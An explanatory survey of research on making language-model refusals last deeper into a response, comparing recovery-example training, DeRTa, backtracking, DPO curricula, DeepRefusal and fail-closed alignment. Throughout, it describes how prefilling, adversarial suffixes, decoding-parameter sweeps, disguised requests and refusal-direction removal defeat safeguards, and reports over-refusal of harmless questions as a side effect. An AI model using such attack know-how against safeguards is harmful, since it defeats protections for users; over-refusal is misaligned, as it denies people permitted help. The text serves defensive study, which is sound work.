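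Their own update rule doesn't give that result. By the sixth step the probability of staying in the refusal is already 1.04, and by the 65th it is about 1.43, with −0.43 for leaving. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that entries can leave the range from 0 to 1, so they set negative entries to zero and rescale each row to add up to 1, which turns 1.43 and −0.43 into 1 and 0. The near-certain refusal in the example therefore comes from this correction. The proof also uses the learning rate that brings the probability of staying to 1. In this example that rate is 0.03, but the theorem requires a rate above 0.08.

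The theory also assumes that a model never leaves a refusal once it has produced one. This assumption includes much of what the theorem is meant to establish, and it conflicts with the example, where the model initially leaves a refusal 30% of the time. Real models don't behave this way either, since Lyu and colleagues diverted them by inserting harmful text partway through a refusal.

The theory also does not really establish how deep a refusal must be. Kao and colleagues number the refusal states and define the greatest safety depth as the highest-numbered state that becomes δ-absorbing. But the transition matrix does not represent positions in an answer, and the required number of steps is the same for every refusal state. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, still describes the best depth as an open question.

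Kao and colleagues argue that adding models to an ensemble, in which several models handle the same request, can make up for shallow training in each. Under their strictest rule, the ensemble fails if any model produces harmful text. To keep the overall risk below 10% with five models, each must then have a risk of at most 2%, which is harder to achieve than 10% for a single model. With majority voting, their formula allows 25 models to each have a risk of about 29% for the same overall limit, but only if they fail independently, and models with similar training probably wouldn't.

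The experiments on real models are small. Kao and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on 100 harmful instructions and scored its answers to HEx-PHI with a judge model of only a billion parameters. The average safety score was 0.42 with refusals at the start of the training answers and 0.46 with refusals placed later. A variant that rotated the order of phrases in the training answers reached 0.61. The gap between 0.42 and 0.46 is smaller than the typical variation between categories of request, so it is weak evidence about the value of placing refusals later.

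In the two-state example, training also leaves the bottom row unchanged. A prefilling attack starts the model in "other text", where the chance of moving to a refusal at each step is 0.2 both before and after training. Training would have to raise that chance for the model to resist the attack.

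## How is a model trained to refuse after it has started to comply?

Ordinary safety data contain almost no refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer, so Qi and colleagues created what they call safety recovery examples. They cut harmful answers off after a random number of tokens, attached a refusal at the cut, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to write that refusal. The resulting model resisted prefilling far better than the original, but adversarial suffixes still worked against it fairly often.

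### Two ways to make a harmful answer improbable

The probability of a particular answer is a product with one factor per token, so training can make a harmful answer improbable by shrinking any of the factors. Take a harmful answer of three tokens and three invented models:

| Model | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Whole answer | Rest of the answer once token 1 is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
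| No safety training | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Only the first token suppressed | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0008 | 0.81 |
| All three tokens suppressed | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.0008 | 0.009 |

Without an attack, both safety-trained models write this answer about eight times in 10,000. If an attacker supplies the first token, the model that suppresses only that token completes the answer 81% of the time, the same rate as the model with no safety training. The model that suppresses all three tokens completes it less than 1% of the time.

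Qi and colleagues consider the extreme shallow case, in which the model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 and every later token a probability of 1. Supplying that first token is then enough to make the model give the whole harmful answer, which it would never start on its own. They want a model that is unlikely to continue a harmful answer after its first k tokens, for every k up to the length of the answer, or at least up to some large number.

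Recovery examples make a harmful continuation less likely indirectly, by making a refusal more probable at the point where the harmful text would continue. The probabilities of all possible tokens at any position add up to 1, so if training raises the probability of a refusal's first token from 0.01 to 0.9 at that point, all other tokens, including the next harmful one, have a combined probability of 0.1.

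### What a recovery example looks like

Each example is built from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Suppose the harmful answer begins "Step 1: take the [withheld]" and the refusal is "I cannot fulfill your request." If k, the number of tokens taken from the start of the harmful answer, is 5, and each word, number and punctuation mark counts as a token, the model receives the request followed by "Step 1: take the" and must learn to continue with the refusal.

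The join is abrupt and can fall in the middle of a sentence, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the text isn't coherent.

The loss covers only the tokens of the refusal. The harmful opening, like the request, is part of the context, so training doesn't teach the model to write it.

Most of the training signal should fall on the improbable token that starts the refusal, as in ordinary refusal training. Ordinary training always puts that token first in the answer, but a recovery example can put it sixth or sixtieth. Recovery examples would therefore address both explanations for shallow alignment in the previous section, because they add late refusals to the data and allow late positions to receive a large gradient.

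### The training objective

A model that trained only on recovery examples might learn to break off any answer, harmless ones included. The objective therefore has a second part, made of ordinary answers to harmless requests:

loss = α · E[ −ln π(r | x, h₍ₖ₎) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −ln π(y′ | x′) ]

Here h₍ₖ₎ is the first k tokens of the harmful answer, x′ is a harmless request, y′ is the answer to it, and E is an average over the training data. In the first term, the average also runs over k. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal at the start of the answer. Otherwise, k is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. The weight α is 0.2, so the harmless answers get most of the weight in the objective.

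The safety data consist of only 256 triplets. Most of the harmful requests come from an existing collection of red-teaming prompts, which people wrote to provoke bad answers, and none of them appear in the test sets. Llama-2-7B-Chat generated the refusals. Qi and colleagues generated the harmful answers with a copy of the same model that they had fine-tuned to stop refusing.

The harmless requests come from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and the original Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the answers to these too. This choice makes the second term a kind of anchor. Let π₀ be the original model. If the answers are plain samples from π₀, then for each harmless request

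E[ −ln π(y′ | x′) ] = constant + KL( π₀(· | x′) ‖ π(· | x′) )

Minimising the term is then the same as keeping the model close to its original version on harmless requests. At the start of training the divergence is zero, so the term has no effect on average. It begins to affect training once the recovery examples change how the model answers harmless questions. Because the harmless answers are complete, they also give the model many examples of continuing to answer late in a response.

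Each training step used 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones, which gives the safety examples a weight of 0.2. Ten passes through 256 triplets in batches of 16 take 160 steps and use 2,560 safety examples. About 1,280 of those would have had a harmful opening, or roughly 13 for each length from 1 to 100 tokens. This is far less training than developers use to build a chat model.

### Side effects on the model

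After the training, the model's KL divergence from the base model over the later tokens of harmful answers was much higher than the original chat model's. This alone doesn't show that the model became safer.

The training made the model only slightly less useful. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers win against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Repeated runs varied by less than half a point, so the drop is probably real. Scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming hardly changed. The largest difference was a gain of 1.3 points on a set of reasoning tasks.

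None of these benchmarks is designed to detect over-refusal, though refusing harmless requests is the obvious way for this kind of training to go wrong.

### Results under attack

Qi and colleagues attacked both the original model and the trained one, which they call the augmented model. They repeated each test at least three times, and the table gives the average attack success rates (ASRs).

| Attack | Test requests | Original model | Augmented model | Relative fall |
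|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% | 92% |
| Adversarial suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% | 50% |
| Adversarial suffix | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% | 71% |
| Decoding parameters | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% | 79% |
| Decoding parameters | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% | 99% |

The prefilling test described earlier used no system prompt and took its openings from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. The augmented model had trained on a different model's harmful answers to different requests. Its low ASRs therefore can't come from memorising particular openings, and the training carried over to harmful text worded by another model.

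But the test openings are similar in length to those used in training. The model was trained on openings of 1 to 100 tokens and tested on openings of 5, 40 and 80 tokens. At 80 tokens, the ASR was again 4.5%. Openings longer than 100 tokens are a harder test.

For the suffix attack, Qi and colleagues used GCG, a standard method that searches for a single string that works on many requests. They ran the search separately against each model, so the augmented model was tested on suffixes found specifically for it. Because the search sometimes fails, they ran it ten times per model and averaged the three most successful runs, which favours the attacker. They also used Llama-2's official system prompt, which makes the attack harder.

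The decoding-parameter attack sampled answers across 20 temperatures, nine values of top-k and 20 values of top-p, with no system prompt. An automatic scorer picked the most harmful answer to each request, and only that answer counted towards the ASR. MaliciousInstruct is the set of harmful requests from the paper that introduced this attack.

The attacker here has many tries at each request, so the fall from 54.9% to 11.3% can look less impressive than the prefilling result. If the settings varied one at a time, there were 49 answers to each request. If we also assume, unrealistically, that every answer to every request was equally risky, the formula from the first section puts the chance that an answer is harmful at about 1.6% for the original model and 0.24% for the augmented one.

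The augmented model did much better on MaliciousInstruct than on HEx-PHI, although the original model had done worse on MaliciousInstruct. This reversal is harder to explain. One possibility is that some HEx-PHI requests, such as those for tailored financial advice, don't look dangerous, so the model is less likely to stop halfway through the answer.

### Why suffixes still get through

Recovery training is meant to lower *b* in the earlier formula, a · b, where *a* is the probability that an answer opens without a refusal and *b* is the probability that such an answer turns out harmful. Prefilling sets *a* to 1, so the ASR under prefilling directly estimates *b*. For the augmented model, this ASR is below 5%.

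On the same HEx-PHI requests, suffixes had an attack success rate (ASR) of 18.4% against the retrained model, four times the rate for prefilling, even though only the suffix test used a protective system prompt. If suffixes did nothing except produce a compliant opening, their ASR could hardly exceed the prefilling rate. Against the original model, suffixes succeeded less often than a 40-token prefill (36.5% versus 57.0%), as one would expect if they only made a compliant opening more likely.

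The suffixes that work against the augmented model probably do more than change the opening. A suffix stays in the context while the model writes the whole answer, so it may make late refusals less likely as well as early ones. The model may also recover well from openings like those in its training data but less well from the ones that a suffix induces. Counting how often the augmented model starts to comply under a suffix, and how often it then stops, would help distinguish these explanations.

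Qi and colleagues also tried three attacks that disguise the request or wrap it in unusual instructions. Two had barely worked on the original model. An attack using ciphers had an ASR of 0% before and after the training, and a set of jailbreaks from the internet went from 4.0% to 0%. The training wasn't designed for the third attack, which presents harmful requests as code, but it reduced that attack's ASR from 82.5% to a still high 53.5%.

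Qi and colleagues say they wanted to show that deeper alignment is feasible and useful, and that their version isn't meant to stop every jailbreak. None of the attacks in these tests had been redesigned to get around recovery training, and harmful fine-tuning could still undo much of the protection.

### How much comes from the recovery examples?

Qi and colleagues started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already been through Meta's full safety training. Meta hasn't released the data or the procedure, so the researchers could only add recovery examples after the original training. They call this inherently sub-optimal and planned to build the full process themselves.

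The results therefore don't show what would happen if a developer included recovery examples from the start. The examples might work better then, since the model would learn early and late refusals together. But later training might erode the effect, because RLHF rarely samples the harmful openings needed to reinforce recovery.

Starting from an aligned model also makes the share of recovery examples easier to vary. Qi and colleagues repeated the training with different probabilities of adding a harmful opening to a safety example:

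| Safety examples with a harmful opening | ASR, no prefill | ASR, 40-token prefill | ASR, 80-token prefill | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 51.8% |
| 25% | 0% | 6.4% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| 50% | 0% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 49.5% |
| 75% | 0% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 49.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 48.7% |

A larger share improves resistance to prefilling but slightly lowers the AlpacaEval score. A 25% share gives most of the benefit against a 40-token prefill and lowers the score by only 0.6 points. In the last row, every safety example had a harmful opening, so the training data contained no refusals at the start of an answer. Surprisingly, the model still refused every plain request, presumably because Meta's training had already taught it to. A model learning to refuse for the first time would probably need both kinds of example.

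The table does not include a model that received the same extra training without harmful openings, so some of the improvement could in principle come from 160 more steps of safety training of any kind. The closest substitute is a version of the augmented model trained on harmful openings of at most five tokens. Its ASR under a 40-token prefill was 41.8%, compared with 4.5% for the version trained on openings of up to 100 tokens. The rest of the recipe was the same, so most of the protection against long prefills must come from training on long openings.

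### Tests by other researchers

Bach and colleagues included the method in a comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found an even larger effect. The ASR fell from 23.0% to 0.8% under prefilling and from 51.0% to 1.6% under GCG suffixes. The original model's 51.0% has a standard deviation of 42.9 points, so the suffix attack must have worked very well in some cases and badly in others. Qi and colleagues reported only their most successful searches, which may partly explain why they found a much higher rate for the augmented model, 19.0% on AdvBench.

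Llama-2 may be unusually easy to protect. In Bach and colleagues' prefilling test, the ASR before any extra training was 23.0% for Llama-2 but much higher for three newer models: 90.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 96.1% for Qwen-3-8B. Their comparison with recovery examples covers only Llama-2, so it doesn't show how far the method would reduce these higher rates.

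*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) tested this kind of training on Llama-2-7B and a newer model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, as a baseline for its own defence. With a harmful opening of 100 tokens, the trained Gemma model refused about 90% of the time, whereas ordinary models rarely refused at such depths. This figure measures refusals by keyword matching on the next 50 tokens, so it can't be compared directly with the ASRs above, but it suggests that recovery training against prefilling can work on models other than Llama-2.

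The benefit to Gemma did not extend to attacks that rephrase the request. Under one such attack, AutoDAN, Zhang and colleagues found an ASR of 92% for the ordinary model and 94% for the trained one. The difference is only one of the 50 AdvBench requests they used, which is too small to be meaningful, but the training clearly brought no improvement. Llama-2 did become more robust in their tests.

On Llama-2, they also found that the extra robustness came with more over-refusal, which the original benchmarks weren't designed to catch. They report that deeper training often led the model to refuse harmless questions at double-digit rates. By contrast, the trained Gemma model refused 12.8% of XSTest, a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, slightly less than the ordinary model's 14.0%. Its refusal rates on standard benchmarks were 2% or lower. The increase in over-refusal seems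 to depend on the model, and perhaps on how cautious it was to begin with.

Other groups have built recovery examples into larger methods. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the safety weight of 0.2 but used harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens, and combined them with changes to the model's internal activations during training. They added these changes because they consider the original method less effective against attacks not covered in training. This view is consistent with the results for disguised code and for AutoDAN on Gemma.

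Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on recovery examples. They argue that this training teaches a model to refuse after it has started to comply but doesn't directly remove its harmful knowledge, which a sophisticated prompt might still bring out. Their method therefore adds a second objective that makes harmful answers less probable.

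## What other training methods make refusal last longer into a response?

Each recovery example teaches a model to switch to a refusal at one point in one harmful answer. Other methods train the model to switch at every point, let it discard what it has written, compare whole safe and harmful answers, or disturb the model's internal activations during training. Several block attacks that training on recovery examples does not. But training that includes harmful openings still gives the lowest attack success rates (ASRs) against prefilling.

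### A refusal at every position

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, attacked the chat version of Llama-3-8B with 800 requests and looked for words of refusal in its answers. In 478 answers such a word appeared within the first five tokens, and in only two did it appear later. Their method, decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), adds a second term to the recovery loss:

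loss = −E[ ln π(r | x, h₍ₖ₎) ] − E[ Σₜ ln π("sorry" | x, h₍ₜ₎) ]

As before, x is a harmful request, r is a refusal and h₍ₖ₎ is the first k tokens of a harmful answer. The first term is an ordinary recovery example, except that the cut can fall anywhere in the harmful answer. The second term trains the model to say "sorry" after every possible cut, so a harmful answer of 200 tokens trains the model to switch to a refusal at 200 points. As with recovery examples, the loss doesn't reward the model for writing the harmful tokens.

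Small increases in the probability of refusing at each token can add up over a response. If training raised the probability of "sorry" to only 5% at every token, a model that samples its answers would have about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of producing 50 harmful tokens without refusing. Yuan and colleagues mostly tested with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so in those tests the model refused only if a refusal became the most probable choice at some point.

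They trained base versions of Llama-3 and Mistral on 3,000 harmful instructions and 60,000 ordinary ones, and rated the answers by hand. On Llama-3-70B they also tried each term of the loss separately:

| Safety training | Request disguised as code | Completion attack | Average of four prompt-only attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 95.0% | 63.6% |
| Harmful openings only | 88.0% | 25.0% | 55.8% |
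| "Sorry" at every position only | 28.0% | 5.0% | 17.6% |
| Both | 21.5% | 4.0% | 11.8% |

The method in the second row is similar to training on recovery examples. It helps a lot against the completion attack, in which the model continues a text instead of answering a user, but not against requests disguised as code. Yuan and colleagues argue that the harm in a disguised request may become apparent only after the model has started writing, which is too late for a model that can refuse only at the start. This is another reason to want late refusals, besides defending against prefilling.

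A late refusal is of little use if the harmful content comes first. Yuan and colleagues therefore recalculated the attack success rates, counting an answer as unsafe if it contained any harmful step. The rates hardly changed, because the model usually stopped before writing anything harmful.

The average score on three tests of mathematics, knowledge and general helpfulness fell only from 81.9 to 81.4. Over-refusal was a much bigger problem, with the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused rising from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest questions to the training data cut this to 18.0% on the remaining questions, but raised the average ASR over six attacks from 8.8% to 13.2%. The added questions came from the same benchmark as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on other harmless requests.

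### A token that discards the answer

A model that refuses after 30 tokens has still shown those 30 tokens to the user. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* by giving the model a special reset token. When the model produces the token, the software removes the earlier part of the response from what the user sees. That text stays in the model's context, which may help the model write a safer second answer.

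The first of two training stages is supervised fine-tuning. The researchers cut a harmful answer at a random point where a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, already rates the text as unsafe, and the model learns to continue with the reset token and a safe answer. Each training example is a recovery example with one extra token. After this stage alone, the Llama-3-8B model used the reset token on only 0.2% of harmful test requests.

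The second stage uses DPO with two kinds of preference pair. In one, a response that starts harmfully, resets and then answers safely is preferred to the full harmful answer. In the other, a safe answer with no reset is preferred to one that starts safely, resets and turns harmful, which discourages needless resets. After this stage, the Llama model reset on 49.9% of harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 1,033 harmful requests without any attack. Adding backtracking to the training reduced the share of unsafe answers from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma-2-2B. But they used the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, to filter the safety data, choose the cuts and judge these answers, so the models may partly have learned what it flags. They report that backtracking also helped under four attacks, including one designed to defeat it.

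The main drawback is slower responses. The model reset on about half of the harmful requests, although only about 5% of the comparison model's answers were unsafe, so many resets must have discarded safe text. On these requests, users waited an average of one second longer to see the first words, and the system produced useful text 12% more slowly. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the Llama model improved from 6.68 to 7.12 and the Gemma model fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

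Operators can adjust how readily the model resets by changing the reset token's score. A small reduction removed most of the delay and kept safety at a similar level, but a large one doubled the share of unsafe answers. The protection from backtracking therefore depends on whoever runs the model. Somebody with the weights could block the token, or read the text that the software is supposed to delete.

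Later versions of backtracking delete less of the answer. In *Backtracking for Safety* (2025), the model can return to any point in its answer, so the user doesn't lose several pages of good text because of one toxic sentence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model identifies the type of violation and then steps back by a stated amount. The 2026 paper also reports a problem with the 2025 method's training data. An instruction-tuned model trained on similar data did much worse than a standard one on a general benchmark judged by Gemini 2.0.

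### What DPO leaves undone

DPO can also serve as the main safety training, without a reset token. For a safe answer y⁺ and a harmful answer y⁻ to the same request, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(βm)

m = ln( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − ln( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the reference model π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before training. The margin m measures how far training has moved the model towards the safe answer and away from the harmful one.

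The gradient is proportional to σ(−βm), where m is the margin. At the start m is 0 and this factor is 0.5. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the factor falls below 0.007 by the time m reaches 50. The margin is a sum over all the tokens in both answers, and the loss depends only on the total. Lowering the probability of a single harmful token from 0.8 to 0.000001 adds 13.6 to the margin. Four such changes in the opening words would take it past 50 and leave almost no gradient for the rest of the answer.

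The loss also has no term for refusing after a harmful opening. When Yuan and colleagues ran DPO on their own safe and harmful answers, it lowered the attack success rate for most attacks but didn't help against requests disguised as code.

Dual-objective optimisation, the method of Zhao and colleagues, keeps the recovery loss separate from its term against harmful answers. Training therefore keeps pushing the model strongly towards the first refusal token until it has learned to refuse at that point, however improbable the harmful answer has become. Under DPO, by contrast, suppressing a few opening tokens of the harmful answer can be enough to satisfy the loss.

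### An easy-to-hard curriculum

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, keep the DPO loss but change the order of the examples, each of which pairs a safe answer with a harmful one. They have a model without safety training answer each request. A pair counts as easy if the model's answer is more like the safe answer, and as hard if it is more like the harmful one. They sort the pairs from easy to hard by this resemblance and divide them into three stages.

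Within each stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. About half of the stage's pairs are available after a quarter of the training steps, and all of them by the end. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference model for the next one. This resets m to zero and restores the gradient to full strength, which may partly explain why the gap between safe and harmful answers jumped at each change of stage.

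The quality of the preference pairs matters too. Kumar and colleagues started with 92,840 pairs from two public datasets and kept only the 10,931 in which a judge model found the preferred answer safe and the rejected one harmful. In one dataset, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe. In the other, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, and some were refusals. DPO on the unfiltered pairs would sometimes have taught the model to comply with harmful requests.

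To see how deep the training went, they measured how much it suppressed each token of 200 harmful answers:

δ(t) = ln π_unaligned(yₜ | x, y₍ₜ₋₁₎) − ln π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₍ₜ₋₁₎)

Averaged over positions 20 to 100, total suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. If the logarithms are natural, standard DPO made a typical harmful token 27 times less probable, and the curriculum made it about 8,000 times less probable.

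Standard DPO therefore already affected tokens well beyond the opening, which fits poorly with the idea that safety training affects only the first few. But a model that suppresses one written answer may still give a harmful answer in other words instead of refusing. The 200 answers also came from the same collection as the training pairs, so the model had learned to avoid text much like them.

Prefilling is a more direct test. The table gives ASRs with 20 harmful tokens supplied, averaged over three training runs.

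| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| Growing pool, fixed reference model | 35.4% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| Three stages, new reference model each time | 36.9% | 43.0% | 24.9% |
| Full curriculum | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

The growing pool and the changing reference model each help, and together they cut the average attack success rate over five attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the judge read the supplied harmful text along with the model's continuation.

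All three models were versions that other people had modified to stop refusing, so the training had to teach refusal from scratch. Kumar and colleagues also tried the curriculum on the original chat models, but for those they report results only on plain requests, which the models already refused nearly every time after standard DPO.

The full curriculum lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points, and XSTest refusals stayed below 2%. The benefit depends heavily on the model and the data. On a noisier dataset about four times as large, the share of harmful answers to plain requests fell from 58.5% to 23.2% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 72.2% to 65.6% for Llama-3-8B.

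### The refusal direction

The remaining two methods act on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. A refusal direction is a direction in this space that largely controls whether the model refuses. Researchers commonly estimate it by subtracting one average from another:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

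Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding r to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, while removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. To remove it from an activation h, one subtracts the part of h that points along it:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r rescaled to length 1. If activations had only two numbers, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then h · r̂ would be 2 and h′ would be (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂.

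Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removed this direction from four chat models, which then gave harmful answers to 60–92% of harmful requests. They also found that six different jailbreaks weakened the direction, by up to 83%. Rewording a request therefore seems to work partly through the same mechanism as tampering with the model's activations.

This may explain why recovery examples do little against some reworded requests. Coalson and Hong found that one attack that disguises the request succeeded against Gemma-2-9B 82.0% of the time, both before and after recovery training. The attack suppressed the trained model's refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction while the model was writing reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, but adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80.0%. At least in this model, refusal still depended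 on one direction that an attacker could suppress after recovery training.

### DeepRefusal: removing the direction at random

Xie and colleagues train the model to refuse even when this direction is removed. They estimate the direction once, then remove it at random during training. Each layer has a 50% chance of being selected, and so does each token position within a selected layer, so the direction is removed at about a quarter of all layer and position combinations. Their full method, DeepRefusal, combines this with the harmful openings used in recovery training.

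Tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct separate the effects of the two parts:

| Training | Prefilling | Request disguised as code | Adversarial suffix | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 86.8% | 87.1% | 24.0% | 92.5% |
| Harmful openings only | 3.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 77.7% |
| Random removal only | 83.7% | 5.2% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Both | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

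Training on harmful openings protects against prefilling, while random removal protects against disguised requests and removal of the direction. Only the two methods together stopped adversarial suffixes. Xie and colleagues present random removal across token positions as a way to make refusal hold at any depth in the answer. The third row is evidence against this, because prefilling worked almost as well as on the original model when the training data had no harmful openings.

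The results were less consistent on other models. Requests disguised as code still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B. On Llama-2-7B, removing a direction re-estimated from the trained model gave an attack success rate of 36.9%.

Llama-3's MMLU score hardly changed, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 75.4 to 72.4. Its conversational ability declined more, with its MT-Bench score falling from 6.89 to 5.94. After training on harmful openings alone, that score was 6.28. The model also refused 29.0% of 200 harmless but alarming requests, compared with 20.0% after training on harmful openings alone, although both training sets included 500 requests of this kind. Removing the direction everywhere instead of at random raised over-refusal to 49.5%.

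### Fail-closed alignment: several directions instead of one

A model trained to refuse without one direction might come to rely on another. Coalson and Hong want models to have several independent refusal directions, any one of which is enough to produce a refusal. They call this fail-closed alignment, after safety systems that block access when a part breaks.

The training runs for ten rounds. Each round searches for a direction in the model's activations whose removal stops the current model from refusing, then removes it and the directions from all earlier rounds at every layer and token. The model is trained to refuse in this state, so it has to learn to refuse without those directions. A second loss term, the KL divergence, keeps the model's token probabilities on harmless requests close to the original model's. The training data contain no responses with harmful openings.

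In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions afterwards raised the share of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. The share reached 97% in a variant that removed only the latest direction in each round, so removing the earlier directions as well in each round seems to make the directions independent. But the model may have fewer than ten working safeguards, since only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests.

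Coalson and Hong compared several defences on five chat models, using the same six attacks and the same judge, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 1.6% for fail-closed training, 3.3% for DeepRefusal and 11.1% for recovery examples. The average for recovery examples was high mostly because of Gemma-2-9B, where the ASR was 39.6%. On the other four models it averaged 4.0%. Latent adversarial training, an older method that perturbs activations to provoke harmful answers, had an average ASR of 2.1%. This wasn't significantly different from the result for fail-closed training, but latent adversarial training takes about five times as much computation per training step.

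A separate test used prefilling attacks with openings of 5 to 25 tokens. The average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but results differed sharply between models. The rate stayed at or below 5.5% for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, so the training protected these models against an attack it had not included. For Llama-3-8B, the rate remained between 83.5% and 87.5%.

Xie and colleagues had found almost the same rate, 83.7%, on the same model when they left out harmful openings. Two groups have now changed how Llama-3-8B represents refusal, and the model remained vulnerable to prefilling both times. It isn't clear why the Gemma and Qwen models behave differently. Coalson and Hong accept that some models may still need explicit training against prefilling.

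Fail-closed training reduces a model's usefulness less than DeepRefusal or training on recovery examples. The average MT-Bench score over the five models fell from 6.6 to 6.3 with fail-closed training, to 5.8 with DeepRefusal and to 4.9 with recovery examples. After fail-closed training, over-refusal was worst in Llama-2-7B, which answered 46% of XSTest questions, down from 72%. On Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model from 2026, DeepRefusal gave a lower attack success rate than fail-closed training (0.7% against 1.9%), but the DeepRefusal model answered only 38% of XSTest questions, while the fail-closed model answered all of them.

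### Can the methods be ranked?

The table gives one safety result for each method, from a prefilling test in three of the five cases.

| Method | Harmful openings in training? | Models | Test | ASR without and with the method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeRTa | Yes, at every position | Llama-3-70B | Completion attack | 95.0% → 4.0% | XSTest refusals from 18.8% to 64.0% before extra data |
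| Backtracking | Yes, up to a flagged point | Llama-3-8B | Plain requests | 5.2% → 1.5% | One second's delay on harmful requests |
| Staged DPO curriculum | No | Three models of 8–9 billion parameters | 20-token prefill | 45.3% → 22.6% | Up to 3.0 points on MMLU |
| DeepRefusal | Yes, 20–25 tokens | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Prefilling | 86.8% → 0.4% | MT-Bench from 6.89 to 5.94 |
| Fail-closed alignment | No | Five chat models | 5- to 25-token prefill | 49.6% → 21.7% | MT-Bench from 6.6 to 6.3 |

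These rows don't give a fair ranking of the methods, because the baselines and tests differ. For the first three methods, "without" means the same starting model after ordinary training on similar data. For the last two, it means a finished chat model that its developer had already safety-trained. The completion attack is a different test from prefilling, and the backtracking row involves no attack.

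The judges differ as well. Yuan and colleagues rated answers by hand, Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, and Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. When Kumar and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 200 answers, GPT-4o-mini matched 93.0% of the labels and Llama Guard 2 matched 84.5%. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were harmful answers that it labelled safe.

The same defence can produce very different results in different studies. When Llama-3-8B had been given recovery training, adversarial suffixes succeeded 50.0% of the time in tests by Xie and colleagues but 8.5% of the time in tests by Coalson and Hong, although the figures for the untreated model were fairly close (24.0% and 17.5%). This gap is larger than most of the differences between methods.

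Comparisons within one study are more reliable. In the broadest, by Coalson and Hong, fail-closed alignment did better on average than DeepRefusal and training on recovery examples. But the six attacks in that comparison didn't include prefilling. Coalson and Hong tested prefilling separately, and there they compared fail-closed models only with undefended ones.

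## How far into a response does the protection last, and can checks during generation extend it?

Qi and colleagues used harmful openings of at most 100 tokens, but an attacker who can write the start of an answer can make it much longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues tried openings of up to 2,500 tokens. At 500 tokens, a Gemma model with recovery training still refused about half the time, while the same model without that training almost never did. They also found that interrupting the model at regular intervals often restores the refusal, provided the attacker doesn't control the software that interrupts it.

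### Prefills of hundreds of tokens

Like Qi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues took their harmful text from a GPT model that no longer refused after fine-tuning. This model complied with every request in AdvBench, StrongREJECT, HEx-PHI and JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. To test another model at a depth of d tokens, they gave it the first d tokens of one of these answers and let it continue. They counted the continuation as a refusal if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared within the next 50 tokens.

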